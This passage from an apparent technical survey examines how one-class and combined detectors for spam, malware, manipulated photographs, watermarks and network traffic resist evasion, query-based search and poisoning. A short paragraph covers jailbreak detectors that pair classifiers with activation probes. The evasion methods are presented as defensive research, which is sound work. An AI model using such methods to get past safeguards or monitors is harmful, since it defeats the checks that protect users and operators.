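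On PDF files, the one-class members started out somewhat better than on spam, and they overtook the two-class model once the attacker could add enough keywords. The combined system did better than any of its members under attack, but slightly worse than the two-class model when there was no attack. Its detection rate fell more slowly than on spam, which Biggio and Corona attribute to the attacker being able only to add keywords.

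### Manipulated photographs

Barni and colleagues trained one detector for each of three manipulations: enlarging a photograph by a factor of 1.3, smoothing it with a three-by-three-pixel median filter, and increasing its local contrast. They described each image with 686 features, which record how often various combinations of brightness differences occur between neighbouring pixels. All four classifiers in each detector were support vector machines with Gaussian kernels.

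Without an attack, the two-class model had an AUC of 1.00 for every manipulation, and the combined system had 0.99. The one-class model trained only on benign examples had 0.96 for resizing, 0.99 for median filtering and 0.95 for contrast. The one trained only on malicious examples had 0.96, 0.99 and 0.97, respectively.

The next test applied JPEG compression or random noise to the images. The detectors had not been trained on images altered in either way. The table shows how accurately they detected resizing. A lower JPEG quality means stronger compression.

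| Processing | Two-class | Benign-only | Malicious-only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality 98 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| JPEG quality 95 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| JPEG quality 90 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| JPEG quality 85 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Weakest noise | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Second weakest | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Second strongest | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
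| Strongest noise | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Compression hurt the benign-only member most, while the combined system stayed within two percentage points of the two-class model. The combined system was more accurate than the two-class model at every noise level. The one-class members became more accurate as the noise increased, though it is unclear why. At the strongest noise level, the malicious-only member alone did better than the combined system.

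Barni and colleagues attacked each detector with 100 manipulated images and gave the attacker perfect knowledge of the detector. The attack estimates how each pixel affects the score, changes a limited share of the pixels, and repeats these steps until the image crosses the decision boundary.

Aimed at the two-class model alone, the attack succeeded on every image in a single round. None of these altered images fooled the combined system. Aimed at the combined system, it again succeeded on every image, but usually after more than one round and with more distortion:

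| | Resizing | Median filter | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE, attack on the two-class model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| MSE, attack on the combined system | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Pixels changed, attack on the two-class model | 9.5% | 15.1% | 12.3% |
| Pixels changed, attack on the combined system | 13.4% | 25.1% | 15.1% |

The mean squared error rose by a factor of 1.7 for resizing, 2.7 for median filtering and 1.6 for contrast. These ratios come from the paper's table, though its text describes the increases differently. Because the error is squared, the corresponding distance grew by only about 30%, 65% and 26%.

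All of these distortions are tiny. The largest error in the table, 0.60, corresponds to a typical change of 0.77 levels on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. To get a resized photograph past the two-class model, the attacker changed about one pixel in ten by roughly one level. To get it past the combined system, she changed about one in seven, again mostly by one level. The combined system makes the attacker alter the image more, but on these data the changes are still too small to see.

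Barni and colleagues also attacked a two-class neural network with a different method. The network classified blocks of 128 by 128 pixels, and the attacker had to change the classification of half the blocks in an image. The attack required an MSE of 0.055 for resizing, 0.094 for median filtering and 0.347 for contrast. Attacking the combined system required a higher MSE in all three cases. Attacking the two-class support vector machine required a higher MSE than attacking the network for resizing and median filtering, but a lower one for contrast.

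### What the combiner learned

The attack on the combined system left behind a set of images that the system accepted. Barni and colleagues checked what each member made of them:

| Member | Resizing | Median filter | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class member still flagged | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Benign-only member still rejected | 99% | 80% | 77% |
| Malicious-only member still recognised as manipulated | 91% | 79% | 86% |

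So in most cases the system accepted an image that two of its three members classified as manipulated. Barni and colleagues take the one-class members' resistance as evidence that closed regions are hard to attack, but it also means the attacker could get past the combiner without entering the benign-only region.

The combiner's settings suggest an explanation. For all three manipulations, the search chose 2⁻¹⁰ for both γ and ν, the smallest value available. With n = 700 training images, νn is about 0.68, so the combiner cannot leave any of them outside its region. Because γ is so small, the kernel exp(−γs²), where s is the distance between two sets of scores, is close to 1 − γs² unless s approaches 32. If the scores of benign images are much less than 32 apart, the combiner's region is roughly the smallest ball that contains the scores of all 700 training images.

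A ball has the same radius in every direction, so its size depends more on a member whose scores vary a lot among benign images than on one whose scores hardly vary. Suppose, leaving out the third member, that benign images get two-class scores between 2 and 4 and benign-only scores between 0 and 0.4, and that each member on its own accepts scores of zero or more. The smallest disc containing all such pairs of scores is centred at (3, 0.2) and has a radius of 1.02.

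| Input | Two-class score | Benign-only score | Distance from centre | Combiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical benign image | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0 | accepts |
| Attack that stops just past the two-class boundary | 0.1 | −0.3 | 2.9 | flags |
| Attack on the combiner | 2.5 | −0.3 | 0.7 | accepts |

The second row matches the attacks on the two-class model, which the combined system always caught. The third matches the attacks on the combined system, which got through even though the benign-only member rejected them. A benign-only score of −0.3 is far outside that member's normal range, but a deviation of 0.5 is small compared with the radius of the disc.

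Rescaling the scores changes the result. If the designer first multiplies the benign-only scores by five, both scores vary by the same amount among benign images. The disc is then centred at (3, 1) with a radius of 1.41. The attack in the third row moves to (2.5, −1.5), which is 2.5 from the centre, so the combiner flags it. Barni and colleagues' formula does not rescale the members' scores.

The example also raises a doubt about the comparison with the two-class model. Raising the two-class threshold from 0 to 2, without the combiner, would give the same three verdicts as in the table. In the experiment, the two-class threshold was zero, the attack stopped just past the boundary, and the scores of untouched and manipulated images were far apart. A stricter threshold might therefore have caught the same attacks with few extra errors on unattacked images. Part of the extra distortion may come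 from the combiner's stricter requirement for the two-class score rather than from the one-class members. Barni and colleagues note that the two-class member did in fact fail by a wide margin in the attacks on the whole system.

This doubt applies much less to the spam and PDF results. Biggio and Corona compared all the classifiers at the same low false positive rates, so the two-class model already had a strict threshold. Their attacker also pushed the score as far as her budget allowed instead of stopping at the boundary.

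A designer can rule out the third row by accepting an image only if the two-class and benign-only members both accept it. This would have caught at least 77% of the images that fooled the combiner. As with the half-plane and the disc, an attacker would then have to change an image at least as much as it takes to evade the harder of the two members, but a false alarm from either member would become a false alarm for the system. For resizing and contrast, the benign-only member's ν was 1/8, which allows up to 12.5% of its own training images to fall outside its region, so the designer would have to loosen the region before using this rule.

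### A watermark detector with a strict rule

In *Fraternal Twins*, Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) built a detector for digital watermarks, faint patterns that copyright owners add to images to trace illegal copies. The detector combines a two-class model with a one-class model whose output can override it. A simple watermark detector measures how strongly an image correlates with the pattern and reports a watermark if the correlation exceeds a threshold, which amounts to a two-class classifier with a flat boundary.

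The attacker has a watermarked image and wants to remove the pattern without spoiling the picture. She doesn't know the pattern, but she can submit images and see whether the detector finds a watermark. In the test, she first looks for any image on the detector's boundary, for instance by turning more and more pixels grey. She then submits many slightly different images around that point to work out which way the boundary runs. The images she submits during this search don't have to look like real pictures.

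Quiring and colleagues added a model of plausible images. For each watermarked image, they made versions an honest user might produce, by compressing it, adding or removing noise, or changing the brightness or contrast. The detector measures the average distance from a submitted image to the three most similar versions. If this distance is below a limit δ, the two-class model decides as usual. If not, the detector gives a random answer or blocks further requests from the same source.

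They tested this on 50 greyscale photographs of 128 by 128 pixels. Honest versions that the model hadn't seen were clearly closer to the known versions than the attacker's images were. The effect on the attack depended on δ:

- Between 3,000 and 10,000, the attack failed. The final images still contained a detectable watermark and looked much worse.
- With a higher limit, more of the attacker's images counted as plausible and got honest answers, and she could remove the watermark while keeping the picture in good condition.
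- With a lower limit, honest users got more wrong answers. The attack also began to settle on the boundary of the one-class region, which gave the attacker better-looking images and a new boundary to exploit.

With watermarks, the one-class model helps by keeping an attacker from getting reliable answers while she searches for a way past the detector. Unlike in the spam and photograph tests, the closed region probably doesn't increase the smallest change she needs to make. A watermark is meant to be invisible, so the original image is very close to the watermarked one and should lie well inside the plausible region. An attacker who knew the pattern could subtract it and pass both checks. The defence therefore works only against attackers who have to learn about the detector by querying it. It also requires a separate one-class model for every protected image, and Quiring and colleagues acknowledge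 that legitimate changes the designer didn't anticipate can fall outside the region.

### A neural network version for network traffic

Nowroozi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Employing Deep Ensemble Learning for Improving the Security of Computer Networks*, replaced the support vector machines with neural networks. Their system, SPRITZ-1.5C, uses a convolutional network as the two-class member and two autoencoders as the one-class members, one trained on benign traffic and the other on malicious traffic. A final network makes the decision.

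This last part departs from the original design in two ways. First, the final network has one output for benign and one for malicious, which makes it a two-class classifier, and nothing in the design keeps its acceptance region from extending into empty space. Second, it receives 2,752 internal values from the members instead of their scores: 1,728 from a late layer of the convolutional network and 512 from the compressed code of each autoencoder. Because it never receives the autoencoders' reconstruction errors, the system has no direct way to detect an unfamiliar input that has an ordinary-looking code but is badly reconstructed.

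Nowroozi and colleagues used two datasets. N-BaIoT contains traffic from nine internet-connected devices, including traffic from devices infected with the Mirai and BASHLITE botnets. RIPE Atlas contains measurements from a worldwide network of sensors. Without crafted inputs, the system classified every test example in both datasets correctly. The two-class classifier alone reached 99.98% and 99.76% accuracy on the two datasets, and the autoencoders reached between 98.3% and 98.9%.

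The researchers then ran eight kinds of attack in two ways. They first attacked the two-class member and gave the resulting inputs to the full system, then attacked the full system directly. The table shows the success rates for six of the eight. FGSM takes one step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and BIM and PGD take several smaller steps. DeepFool, L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner search for the smallest change that changes the classifier's output.

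| Attack | Two-class member, N-BaIoT | The same inputs on the full system | Direct attack on the full system, N-BaIoT | Direct attack on the full system, RIPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, strength 0.1 | 98% | 0% | failed | failed |
| BIM | 98% | 0% | failed | 0.2% |
| PGD | 98% | 0% | failed | 10.1% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| L-BFGS | 97% | 0% | 41% | 20.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner, confidence 0 | 100% | 0.01% | 32% | 22% |

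Inputs made to fool the two-class member almost never fooled the full system. The highest rate in any setting was 0.84%. This is only limited evidence that the one-class members help, because attacks on these datasets may rarely carry over from one network to another anyway. Nowroozi and colleagues cite earlier work on both datasets in which only a few attacks carried over. Measuring what the autoencoders contribute would require comparing SPRITZ-1.5C with a system of the same size made only of two-class networks.

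The direct attacks are the better test. Those that succeeded needed larger changes than before. On N-BaIoT, the average change per input value rose from 7.1 to 9.7 for L-BFGS and from 7.0 to 9.8 for Carlini–Wagner. Carlini–Wagner also took more than five times as long to run. However, up to 41% of direct attacks succeeded, and Nowroozi and colleagues call the system secure whenever fewer than half do. That standard is generous, because an attacker with several malicious inputs to choose from and a 41% success rate would need two or three tries on average.

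It is also unclear how much the attacker knew. The paper assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the model but describes the direct attacks as "black-box". This also makes the failed attacks hard to interpret, because a poor search can miss inputs that would fool the classifier.

The earlier system for photographs was still 83% accurate at the strongest noise level tested, compared with 74% for the two-class model. These results don't support Nowroozi and colleagues' claim that the system breaks down completely when noise is added, which they give as one reason for their own design.

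### Related designs

Later work has more often adopted parts of the design than all of it. In *Exploiting One-class classification optimization objectives for increasing adversarial robustness*, Mygdalis and Pitas use one-class objectives to train an ordinary image classifier, without adding more classifiers or training on attacked images. They attribute the weakness of ordinary classifiers to how these arrange images internally, which lets a small change in the middle layers cause a large change in the final classification.

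*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) describes a method by Smutz and Stavrou that treats unusual disagreement among an ensemble's members as a sign of evasion. This check could have caught many of the photographs that fooled Barni and colleagues' combiner, because the two-class member accepted all of them and the benign-only member rejected most.

Combining detectors adds little if they all make the same mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives an example with detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a language model's safety rules. Combining two separate classifier models of different sizes improved robustness only modestly. Combining a classifier with a probe, a small detector that reads the language model's internal activations, improved it more. The probe's ranking of inputs also agreed less with the classifier's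 than the two classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. The probe had learned from the same kind of data as the classifiers, so the difference came from its use of the activations. None of these detectors was a one-class model, but the result supports combining detectors that evaluate inputs in different ways.

Different members may also need different protection. *HALO* (2025) studies systems that sort inputs into known classes and flag inputs that belong to none of them. In a two-dimensional example, an ordinarily trained system made no mistakes until it was attacked, when both its class boundaries and its boundary against unknown inputs failed. Training on attacked versions of the known classes protected the class boundaries but still let disguised unknown inputs through. Training on attacked unknown inputs had the opposite result. If this carries over to one-and-a-half-class systems,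 hardening only the two-class member may not make the benign-only member any harder to fool.

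## What can an attacker do who knows the region is closed?

An attacker who knows that a detector accepts only a closed region can often get her input inside it with little effort. She can imitate benign inputs in the features the detector measures, or use the detector's own verdicts to find the nearest accepted input. If the features come from a neural network, a tiny change to the input may be enough. If the detector keeps learning from its inputs, she can move the region towards her attack. Tests can miss these weaknesses because attack programs tend to stall where a closed detector's score is flat.

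### Imitating benign inputs

A closed region keeps out only inputs whose measured features look unusual, so the detector will accept a harmful input if an attacker can give it ordinary features. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) recounts that two groups (Wagner and Soto; Tan and colleagues) fooled real intrusion detectors in 2002 by modifying exploits to mimic normal behaviour. The detectors monitored sequences of events, such as a program's requests to the operating system. Both groups worked out their modifications by analysing the detectors offline, so they didn't have to send any test attacks.

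The cost of mimicry depends on what the detector measures. Take the monitor described earlier that records how often each byte value occurs in a network packet. Suppose an attack needs m_b bytes of value b, and that value makes up a share p_b of normal traffic. An attacker who can only add bytes has to extend the packet to a total length of at least

N = max over b of m_b / p_b

to match the normal frequencies exactly. If the attack contains 40 bytes of a value that makes up 2% of normal traffic, the packet has to be at least 2,000 bytes long. On a network whose packets hold at most 1,500 bytes, padding alone can't produce an exact match. If normal traffic never contains one of the values, no amount of padding can. A real monitor tolerates some deviation, however, so the attacker needs less padding than this.

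She can also rewrite the attack so that it uses more common byte values. Polymorphic blending, described in 2006, combines this rewriting with padding. Perdisci and colleagues responded in the same year with an ensemble of one-class support vector machines. Each machine uses the frequencies of byte pairs a different distance apart, so the attacker has to match several sets of frequencies at once.

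Measuring more features makes mimicry harder but also makes normal traffic harder to model. There are 65,536 possible pairs of byte values, but a packet of 1,500 bytes contains only 1,499 neighbouring pairs. Almost all the frequencies measured in a single packet are therefore zero, and the rest depend heavily on chance. A designer gains more by choosing features that the attack needs in order to work than by adding more features.

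### Searching with queries

An attacker without a copy of the detector may still be able to submit inputs and observe the verdicts. A spammer, for example, can send test messages to her own account on a public email service. Lowd and Meek asked in 2005 how many such queries an attacker needs to find an accepted input that differs almost as little as possible from the one she would prefer to send. They answered this for detectors with a flat boundary, and Nelson and colleagues extended the answer to many with curved boundaries.

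Let xᴬ be the malicious input the attacker would most like to send. The cost of sending x instead is

A(x) = Σ c_d |x_d − xᴬ_d|

where c_d is the price of changing feature d by one unit. Mathematicians call this a weighted ℓ₁ cost. It suits spam, where each changed word adds to the total and some changes, such as removing a link to the spammer's shop, cost more than others. The attacker accepts any result that costs at most 1 + ε times the minimum. She knows the features and one input that the detector accepts, and she can query any point in the feature space.

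A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Nelson and colleagues prove that if either the accepted set or the flagged set is convex, the attacker can find an evasion that changes the input by close to the minimum needed, using a number of queries that grows polynomially with the number of features D. A half-plane detector makes both sets convex. A ball or ellipsoid around benign data makes the accepted set convex, and a ball around known malware makes the flagged set convex.

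The search is simplest when the flagged set is convex. All inputs that cost at most C form a diamond-shaped region around xᴬ with 2D corners, each of which changes a single feature. If the detector flags every corner, convexity implies that it flags everything in between, so no evasion costs C or less. If it accepts a corner, the attacker has found an evasion at cost C. She can therefore keep a lower limit C_low and an upper limit C_high on the minimum cost, test the corners at √(C_low × C_high), and replace one of the limits with this value. The number of rounds she needs is

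L = log₂( log₂(C_high / C_low) / log₂(1 + ε) ), rounded up

With 500 features, limits that start a factor of 100 apart, and ε = 0.1, this takes 6 rounds of at most 1,000 queries each. The attack always changes only one feature. Nelson and colleagues also give a faster version that needs on the order of L + √L × D queries, and prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer than D. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), a shorter paper by the same group, briefly proves the result about the corners.

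Testing the corners doesn't work when the accepted set is convex, because the diamond can touch that set between its corners. In the earlier two-feature example, an attacker at (4, 6) wants to enter a disc of radius 3.03 around the origin. Changing only one feature can't get her in, because the other stays at 4 or 6, which is already more than the radius. The lowest-cost evasion under ℓ₁ cost with equal weights changes both features, to about (2.15, 2.15), at a cost of 5.71. If she knew the disc, she could find this point efficiently by convex optimisation. Nelson and colleagues show that a randomised search can find a point of near-minimal cost from verdicts alone, again with polynomially many queries.

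The randomised search for a convex accepted set works with any convex cost function, including straight-line distance, but with a convex flagged set, straight-line distance can require exponentially many queries. If the detector flags both points at distance C along each of the D feature axes, the attacker can rule out accepted inputs only within C/√D, which is about C/22 for 500 features. To narrow the gap between C/√D and C, she has to search in other directions too, and the number of directions can grow exponentially with D.

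| Detector | Convex set | ℓ₁ cost | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-plane | both | polynomial | polynomial |
| Ball or ellipsoid around benign data | accepted | polynomial | polynomial |
| Unknown convex region around known attacks | flagged | polynomial | can be exponential |
| Ring or separate islands of benign data | neither | not covered | not covered |

Closing the region may therefore force an attacker to change an input more, without making the smallest successful change hard to find. Requiring an input to pass two detectors with convex accepted sets doesn't change this, since the overlap of two convex sets is convex. One-class support vector machines with Gaussian kernels often fall into the last row of the table. The theorem gives no guarantee for them, but an attacker may still find another way to evade them with a small change.

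Keeping the exact boundary secret gives less protection than one might expect. Reconstructing an entire convex boundary can take exponentially many queries, but an attacker needs to find only one good point on it.

Defenders can limit the number of queries or look for suspicious ones. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that queries centred on the desired attack make it easy to infer what the attacker intends. A mail service that blocks a sender after 100 flagged messages would stop the 500-feature search described above, though perhaps not a spammer who uses many accounts or settles for a message less like the one she wanted to send. A detector that randomises its verdicts or changes during the search also breaks the theorem's assumptions, and some points in the feature space may not correspond to any real email or working program. None of this helps if the detector runs on the attacker's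 own computer, as antivirus software does, because she can then query it as often as she likes.

### Small input changes, large feature changes

A closed region in feature space forces an attacker to make large changes to the input only if distances in the two spaces roughly correspond. Suppose an image's features lie 10 units outside a one-class ball in a neural network's feature space. If a small pixel change moves the features toward the ball by 1,000 times its own size, a change of 0.01 units is enough to enter the ball.

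*Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in image classifiers. At a network's last layer, even a slightly altered image can become indistinguishable from genuine images of the attacker's target class. The network was trained to separate its classes, and that training doesn't make it keep similar images close together at every layer.

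*Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) reports early tests of two detectors meant to reject foreign images, which belong to none of the classes a network has learned. Both detectors accept an image if the network's confidence in its classification exceeds a threshold. One, called ODIN, first adjusts the image and the network's outputs to widen the gap in confidence between familiar and foreign images. The other trains the network to spread its confidence evenly over all classes on artificial images from near the class boundaries.

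The detectors caught close to 85% of unmodified foreign images but missed up to 99.8% of crafted ones. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, averaged 0.99 confidence on familiar images and 0.53 on unmodified foreign ones. The attack raised its confidence on the foreign images to 1.00. An attacker who wants the network to classify her image with high confidence will pass a confidence threshold without extra effort.

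The starting image also mattered for networks that had learned to resist small changes. The table shows how often attacks on CIFAR-10 networks produced the class the attacker had chosen. Adversarial training trains a network on attacked images, and the convex relaxation can prove that a network resists small changes.

| Defence | Attack starts from a familiar image | Attack starts from a foreign image |
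|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 22.9% | 87.9% |
| Convex relaxation | 15.1% | 29.1% |
| ODIN | not applicable | 81.6% |
| Training for even confidence | not applicable | 47.1% |

For adversarial training and the convex relaxation, the foreign images in the table were random noise. Both defences were trained to resist changes only around familiar images, so there was no reason to expect them to resist changes elsewhere.

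None of these systems fits a ball around benign features, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about one-class regions. But a one-class score computed from network features has the same weakness if small input changes can move those features far enough.

Sehwag and colleagues suggest adding an extra class for foreign images and training the network on attacked images of both kinds. The training minimises

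α × (loss on attacked familiar images) + (1 − α) × (loss on attacked foreign images)

where the second term is small if the network puts foreign images in the extra class. Using as little as 0.5% of a foreign dataset considerably improved resistance to attacks that started from that dataset. Some of the improvement carried over to foreign datasets that the training had left out. The remedy gives up the one-class approach, since the network now needs examples of what it should reject, and it probably works best when those examples resemble the attacker's starting points.

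### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

Sotgiu and colleagues tried to close the gap between features and input by checking several layers of a network, assuming that an altered image would look unusual in at least one. Their system, Deep Neural Rejection, is structured much like a one-and-a-half-class classifier. It trains a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel on the outputs of each of three layers, and another machine of the same type combines their scores into one score per class. The system rejects an image unless its highest class score exceeds a threshold θ. As in the one-class version, the Gaussian kernels keep the accepted region close to the training data, but in the space of layer outputs.

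They tested it on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, with θ set to reject 10% of unaltered images. They also designed an attack for a system with a rejection option. It minimises

Ω(x) = s_y(x) − max s_j(x), for classes j other than y and the rejection class

where s_y is the score of the true class. This lowers the score of the true class and raises that of a competing one. In their tests, Deep Neural Rejection slightly outperformed an earlier system that used only the last layer, and both outperformed an undefended network under attack. All of them failed once the alterations were large enough.

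*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021), with four of the system's designers among its co-authors, later found the system much weaker. It reports tests on 100 images with a fixed limit on the alterations. Robust accuracy was 75% under the original attack, meaning that the attack failed on three-quarters of the images. After the researchers repaired the attack, robust accuracy fell to 3%.

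The original attack had not run long enough to converge on any image, and it sometimes got stuck among rejected images. It failed on all ten images in an additional check by Pintor and colleagues, even with no limit on the alterations. This is a clear warning, because an attacker with no limit should always succeed. Sotgiu and colleagues had written that if accuracy doesn't reach zero for very large alterations, the attack may be failing to find a good solution.

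Gaussian kernels make this kind of failure likely. Most attack programs follow the slope of the score, and far from the training data the slope is almost zero. In the earlier hexagon example with γ = 5, an attacker at (3, 0) is at distance d = 2 from the nearest training point. The other points contribute almost nothing, so the slope is about

(1/6) × 2γd × exp(−γd²) = (1/6) × 20 × e^(−20) ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁹

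The slope points in the right direction even where it is tiny, so a program that always moves 0.1 units in that direction gets next to the training point in about 20 steps. A program that instead moves by a tenth of the slope at each step barely moves, which makes the detector seem secure. If the starting point is a few units further out, single-precision arithmetic rounds the slope to exactly zero, and neither program has a direction to follow.

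Pintor and colleagues fixed the attack by running it longer and changing its objective so that it avoided the rejection class. They also tried APGD, a standard attack that adjusts its own step size, with two objectives. Cross-entropy rewards confident errors, and DLR divides one gap between class scores by another. The table includes a second system, a detector by Yu and colleagues, on which the original attack also failed to converge.

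| Attack | Robust accuracy, Deep Neural Rejection | Robust accuracy, detector by Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 77% |
| APGD with DLR | 20% | 68% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 2% | 3% |
| Repaired | 3% | 1% |

DLR did badly against Deep Neural Rejection because the Gaussian kernels gave images outside the training distribution nearly the same low score for every class. DLR's denominator became extremely small, and the objective no longer guided the attack usefully. Anyone who ran only this standard attack would have overestimated the system's robust accuracy by a factor of ten.

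Biggio and Corona's spam tests also used a Gaussian kernel in the combiner but were less exposed to this problem, because scaling down all the slopes doesn't change which words have the steepest slopes. Their results could still understate what a better search would find.

Designers can reduce the risk of a misleading test by checking whether the attack worked properly. Pintor and colleagues propose six automatic checks. One raises a warning if the attack was still making progress in its last ten steps, and another if an altered image fools a simplified copy of the system but not the system itself. A third, which runs the attack without a limit on the alterations, raised a warning for all six recently published robust image classifiers they examined. Passing every check doesn't prove that a detector is secure, since a stronger attack may exist.

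In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed all ten of the detection methods they examined. Many of the methods missed attacks even when the attacker didn't know which one the defender was using. They concluded that the properties thought to distinguish altered images were not intrinsic to those images.

### Checking whether a claim is plausible

A defender can also judge a detection result by what it would imply. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier, although a very slow one. A detector here either assigns an image to a class or rejects it. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or still gives the right class.

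The classifier handles an altered image x′ that lies within ε/2 of x as follows:

1. It runs the detector on x′ and uses the answer if the detector doesn't reject the image.
2. If the detector does reject it, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the class of that image.

The search always finds an input, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector must have given it the right class. A detector that is robust at distance ε therefore yields a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The argument resembles a result about error-correcting codes, that a code able to detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

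Tramèr used this to examine 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than the best then known. For example, Miller and colleagues claimed that their detector had 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best existing classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against a fixed set of attacks that didn't take the detector into account, but some adaptive tests also gave implausible results. Raghuram and colleagues reported good detection of handwritten digits altered by more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. At that distance, an attacker could often substitute a genuine image of another digit, which no detector could recognise as an attack.

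The implied classifier is too slow to use, because the search in the second step is usually intractable for a neural network. Its existence is a reason for doubt only if slow but highly robust classifiers are hard to build. Tramèr offers evidence, though not proof, that they are. Robustness seems to depend more on the amount of training data than on computing power, and the construction requires no additional data.

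Two of the 14 detectors passed the check because they claimed no more than existing classifiers already implied, but their claims could still be false. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a spam or malware filter. It concerns systems that should accept the original input and reject altered versions, whereas a filter should flag the attacker's original input too.

### Moving the region

An attacker who can't get her input into the region may be able to move the region to cover it if the detector retrains on unchecked data. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed this form of poisoning for one of the simplest closed regions, a ball of fixed radius r around the mean c of the training data. The detector adds every input it accepts to its training data and updates the mean. The attacker can send new inputs but can't change or delete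 existing data. Kloft and Laskov assume she always knows the current mean, since she can often observe roughly the same traffic the detector learns from.

Her best input at each step lies on the edge of the ball, in the direction of the attack she wants to send. If the detector has n training inputs, this input moves the mean by about r/n. She repeats the step from the new edge until the ball contains her attack. An attack three radii from the initial mean requires a shift of two radii.

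The number of inputs an attacker needs depends on how the detector treats old data. If it keeps everything, the steps get smaller as the data set grows, so a shift of D radii takes about n(e^D − 1) inputs, where n is the number of inputs at the start. Nelson and Joseph found this exponential growth in 2006. If the detector instead gives each new input a constant weight of 1/n, so that old data gradually lose their influence, the steps stay the same size and the shift takes only nD inputs. The table shows the difference for n = 1,000 if the attacker sends all the new inputs.

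| Shift, in radii | Inputs needed, all data kept | Inputs needed, constant weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 147,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 22 million | 10,000 |

Keeping all data would protect the detector well but would prevent it from adapting when benign inputs change. Discarding old data lets an operator follow new traffic patterns, but it also lets an attacker move the region quickly.

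Kloft and Laskov show that limiting the attacker's share of the traffic puts a ceiling on how far she can move the region, however long she continues. A simple calculation with constant weights illustrates this. Let ν be her share. Her inputs push the mean outwards by νr/n per input on average, while benign inputs pull it back by (1 − ν)/n times its current distance from the original mean. The two balance at a shift of

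ν / (1 − ν) radii

An attacker who sends 5% of the inputs can move the mean by only about 0.05 radii. To move it by two radii, she would have to send two-thirds of all inputs.

The calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting every benign input. But as the ball moves, benign inputs on the far side fall outside it and no longer pull the mean back, which helps the attacker. Each one also causes a false alarm, though. Kloft and Laskov therefore consider a second limit, under which the attacker has to keep the false positive rate below a set level so the operator doesn't notice. This also restricts how much she can gain. Their experiments with real web traffic and real exploits agreed closely with the theory.

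An operator can enforce both limits by capping how much training data comes from any one source and by suspending updates when false alarms increase. The cap depends on the operator's ability to tell sources apart, and an attacker with many machines can look like many users. Suspending updates can stop the detector from retraining when it most needs to, because false alarms also increase when benign traffic changes for ordinary reasons.

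## Can the boundary of a one-class region be trained or proved to be robust?

A designer can train a one-class detector to withstand small changes to its inputs and, for some detectors, can prove how much a change of a given size can affect the output. Both approaches usually reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs, and the proofs cover much smaller changes than a spammer or malware author would make.

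### Adversarial training without malicious examples

Adversarial training looks for the worst small change to each training example and teaches the model to classify the changed version correctly:

minimise the average over (x, y) of max ℓ(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

With only benign data, the label y is always "benign". Training then teaches the detector to accept everything within ε of the benign examples, and a network that accepts every input has zero loss. Training never includes the attack that matters most for a filter, a malicious input altered to look benign.

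The designer therefore has to find or generate negatives, which are inputs the detector should reject. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez et al., 2025) tested the effect of generated negatives on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of industrial products. Under attack, its adversarially trained detector had an AUC of 0.75 with them and 0.11 without them. The designer can instead take negatives from another dataset, but then has to remove any benign inputs from it, and the detector may learn to reject only anomalies like the ones in that dataset.

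### DROCC: searching around the benign data

*DROCC* (Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) generates negatives close to the benign data. It assumes that benign inputs lie on a surface that has far fewer dimensions than the feature space and is nearly flat at short range, and that the training data cover this surface densely. If so, most points outside a small radius r around the training examples are anomalous.

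The method first trains a network briefly to accept the benign examples. It then repeats these steps:

1. Add a random displacement h to a benign example x.
2. Move h in the direction that makes the network more inclined to accept x + h.
3. Rescale h if necessary so that its length is between r and γr, where γ is usually 2.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then update the network so that it accepts x and rejects x + h.

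For example, with r = 1 and γ = 2, step 3 lengthens a displacement of (0.3, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.8) and shortens one of (3, 0) to (2, 0). The search starts from benign data and attacks the detector, and each successful attack becomes a training example.

The "robust" in Deep Robust One-Class Classification (DROCC) means robust to the collapse that threatens Deep SVDD. DROCC resists this collapse because a collapsed network couldn't tell benign examples from the negatives. The main experiments measure accuracy on ordinary anomalies, so they don't show how well DROCC resists evasion.

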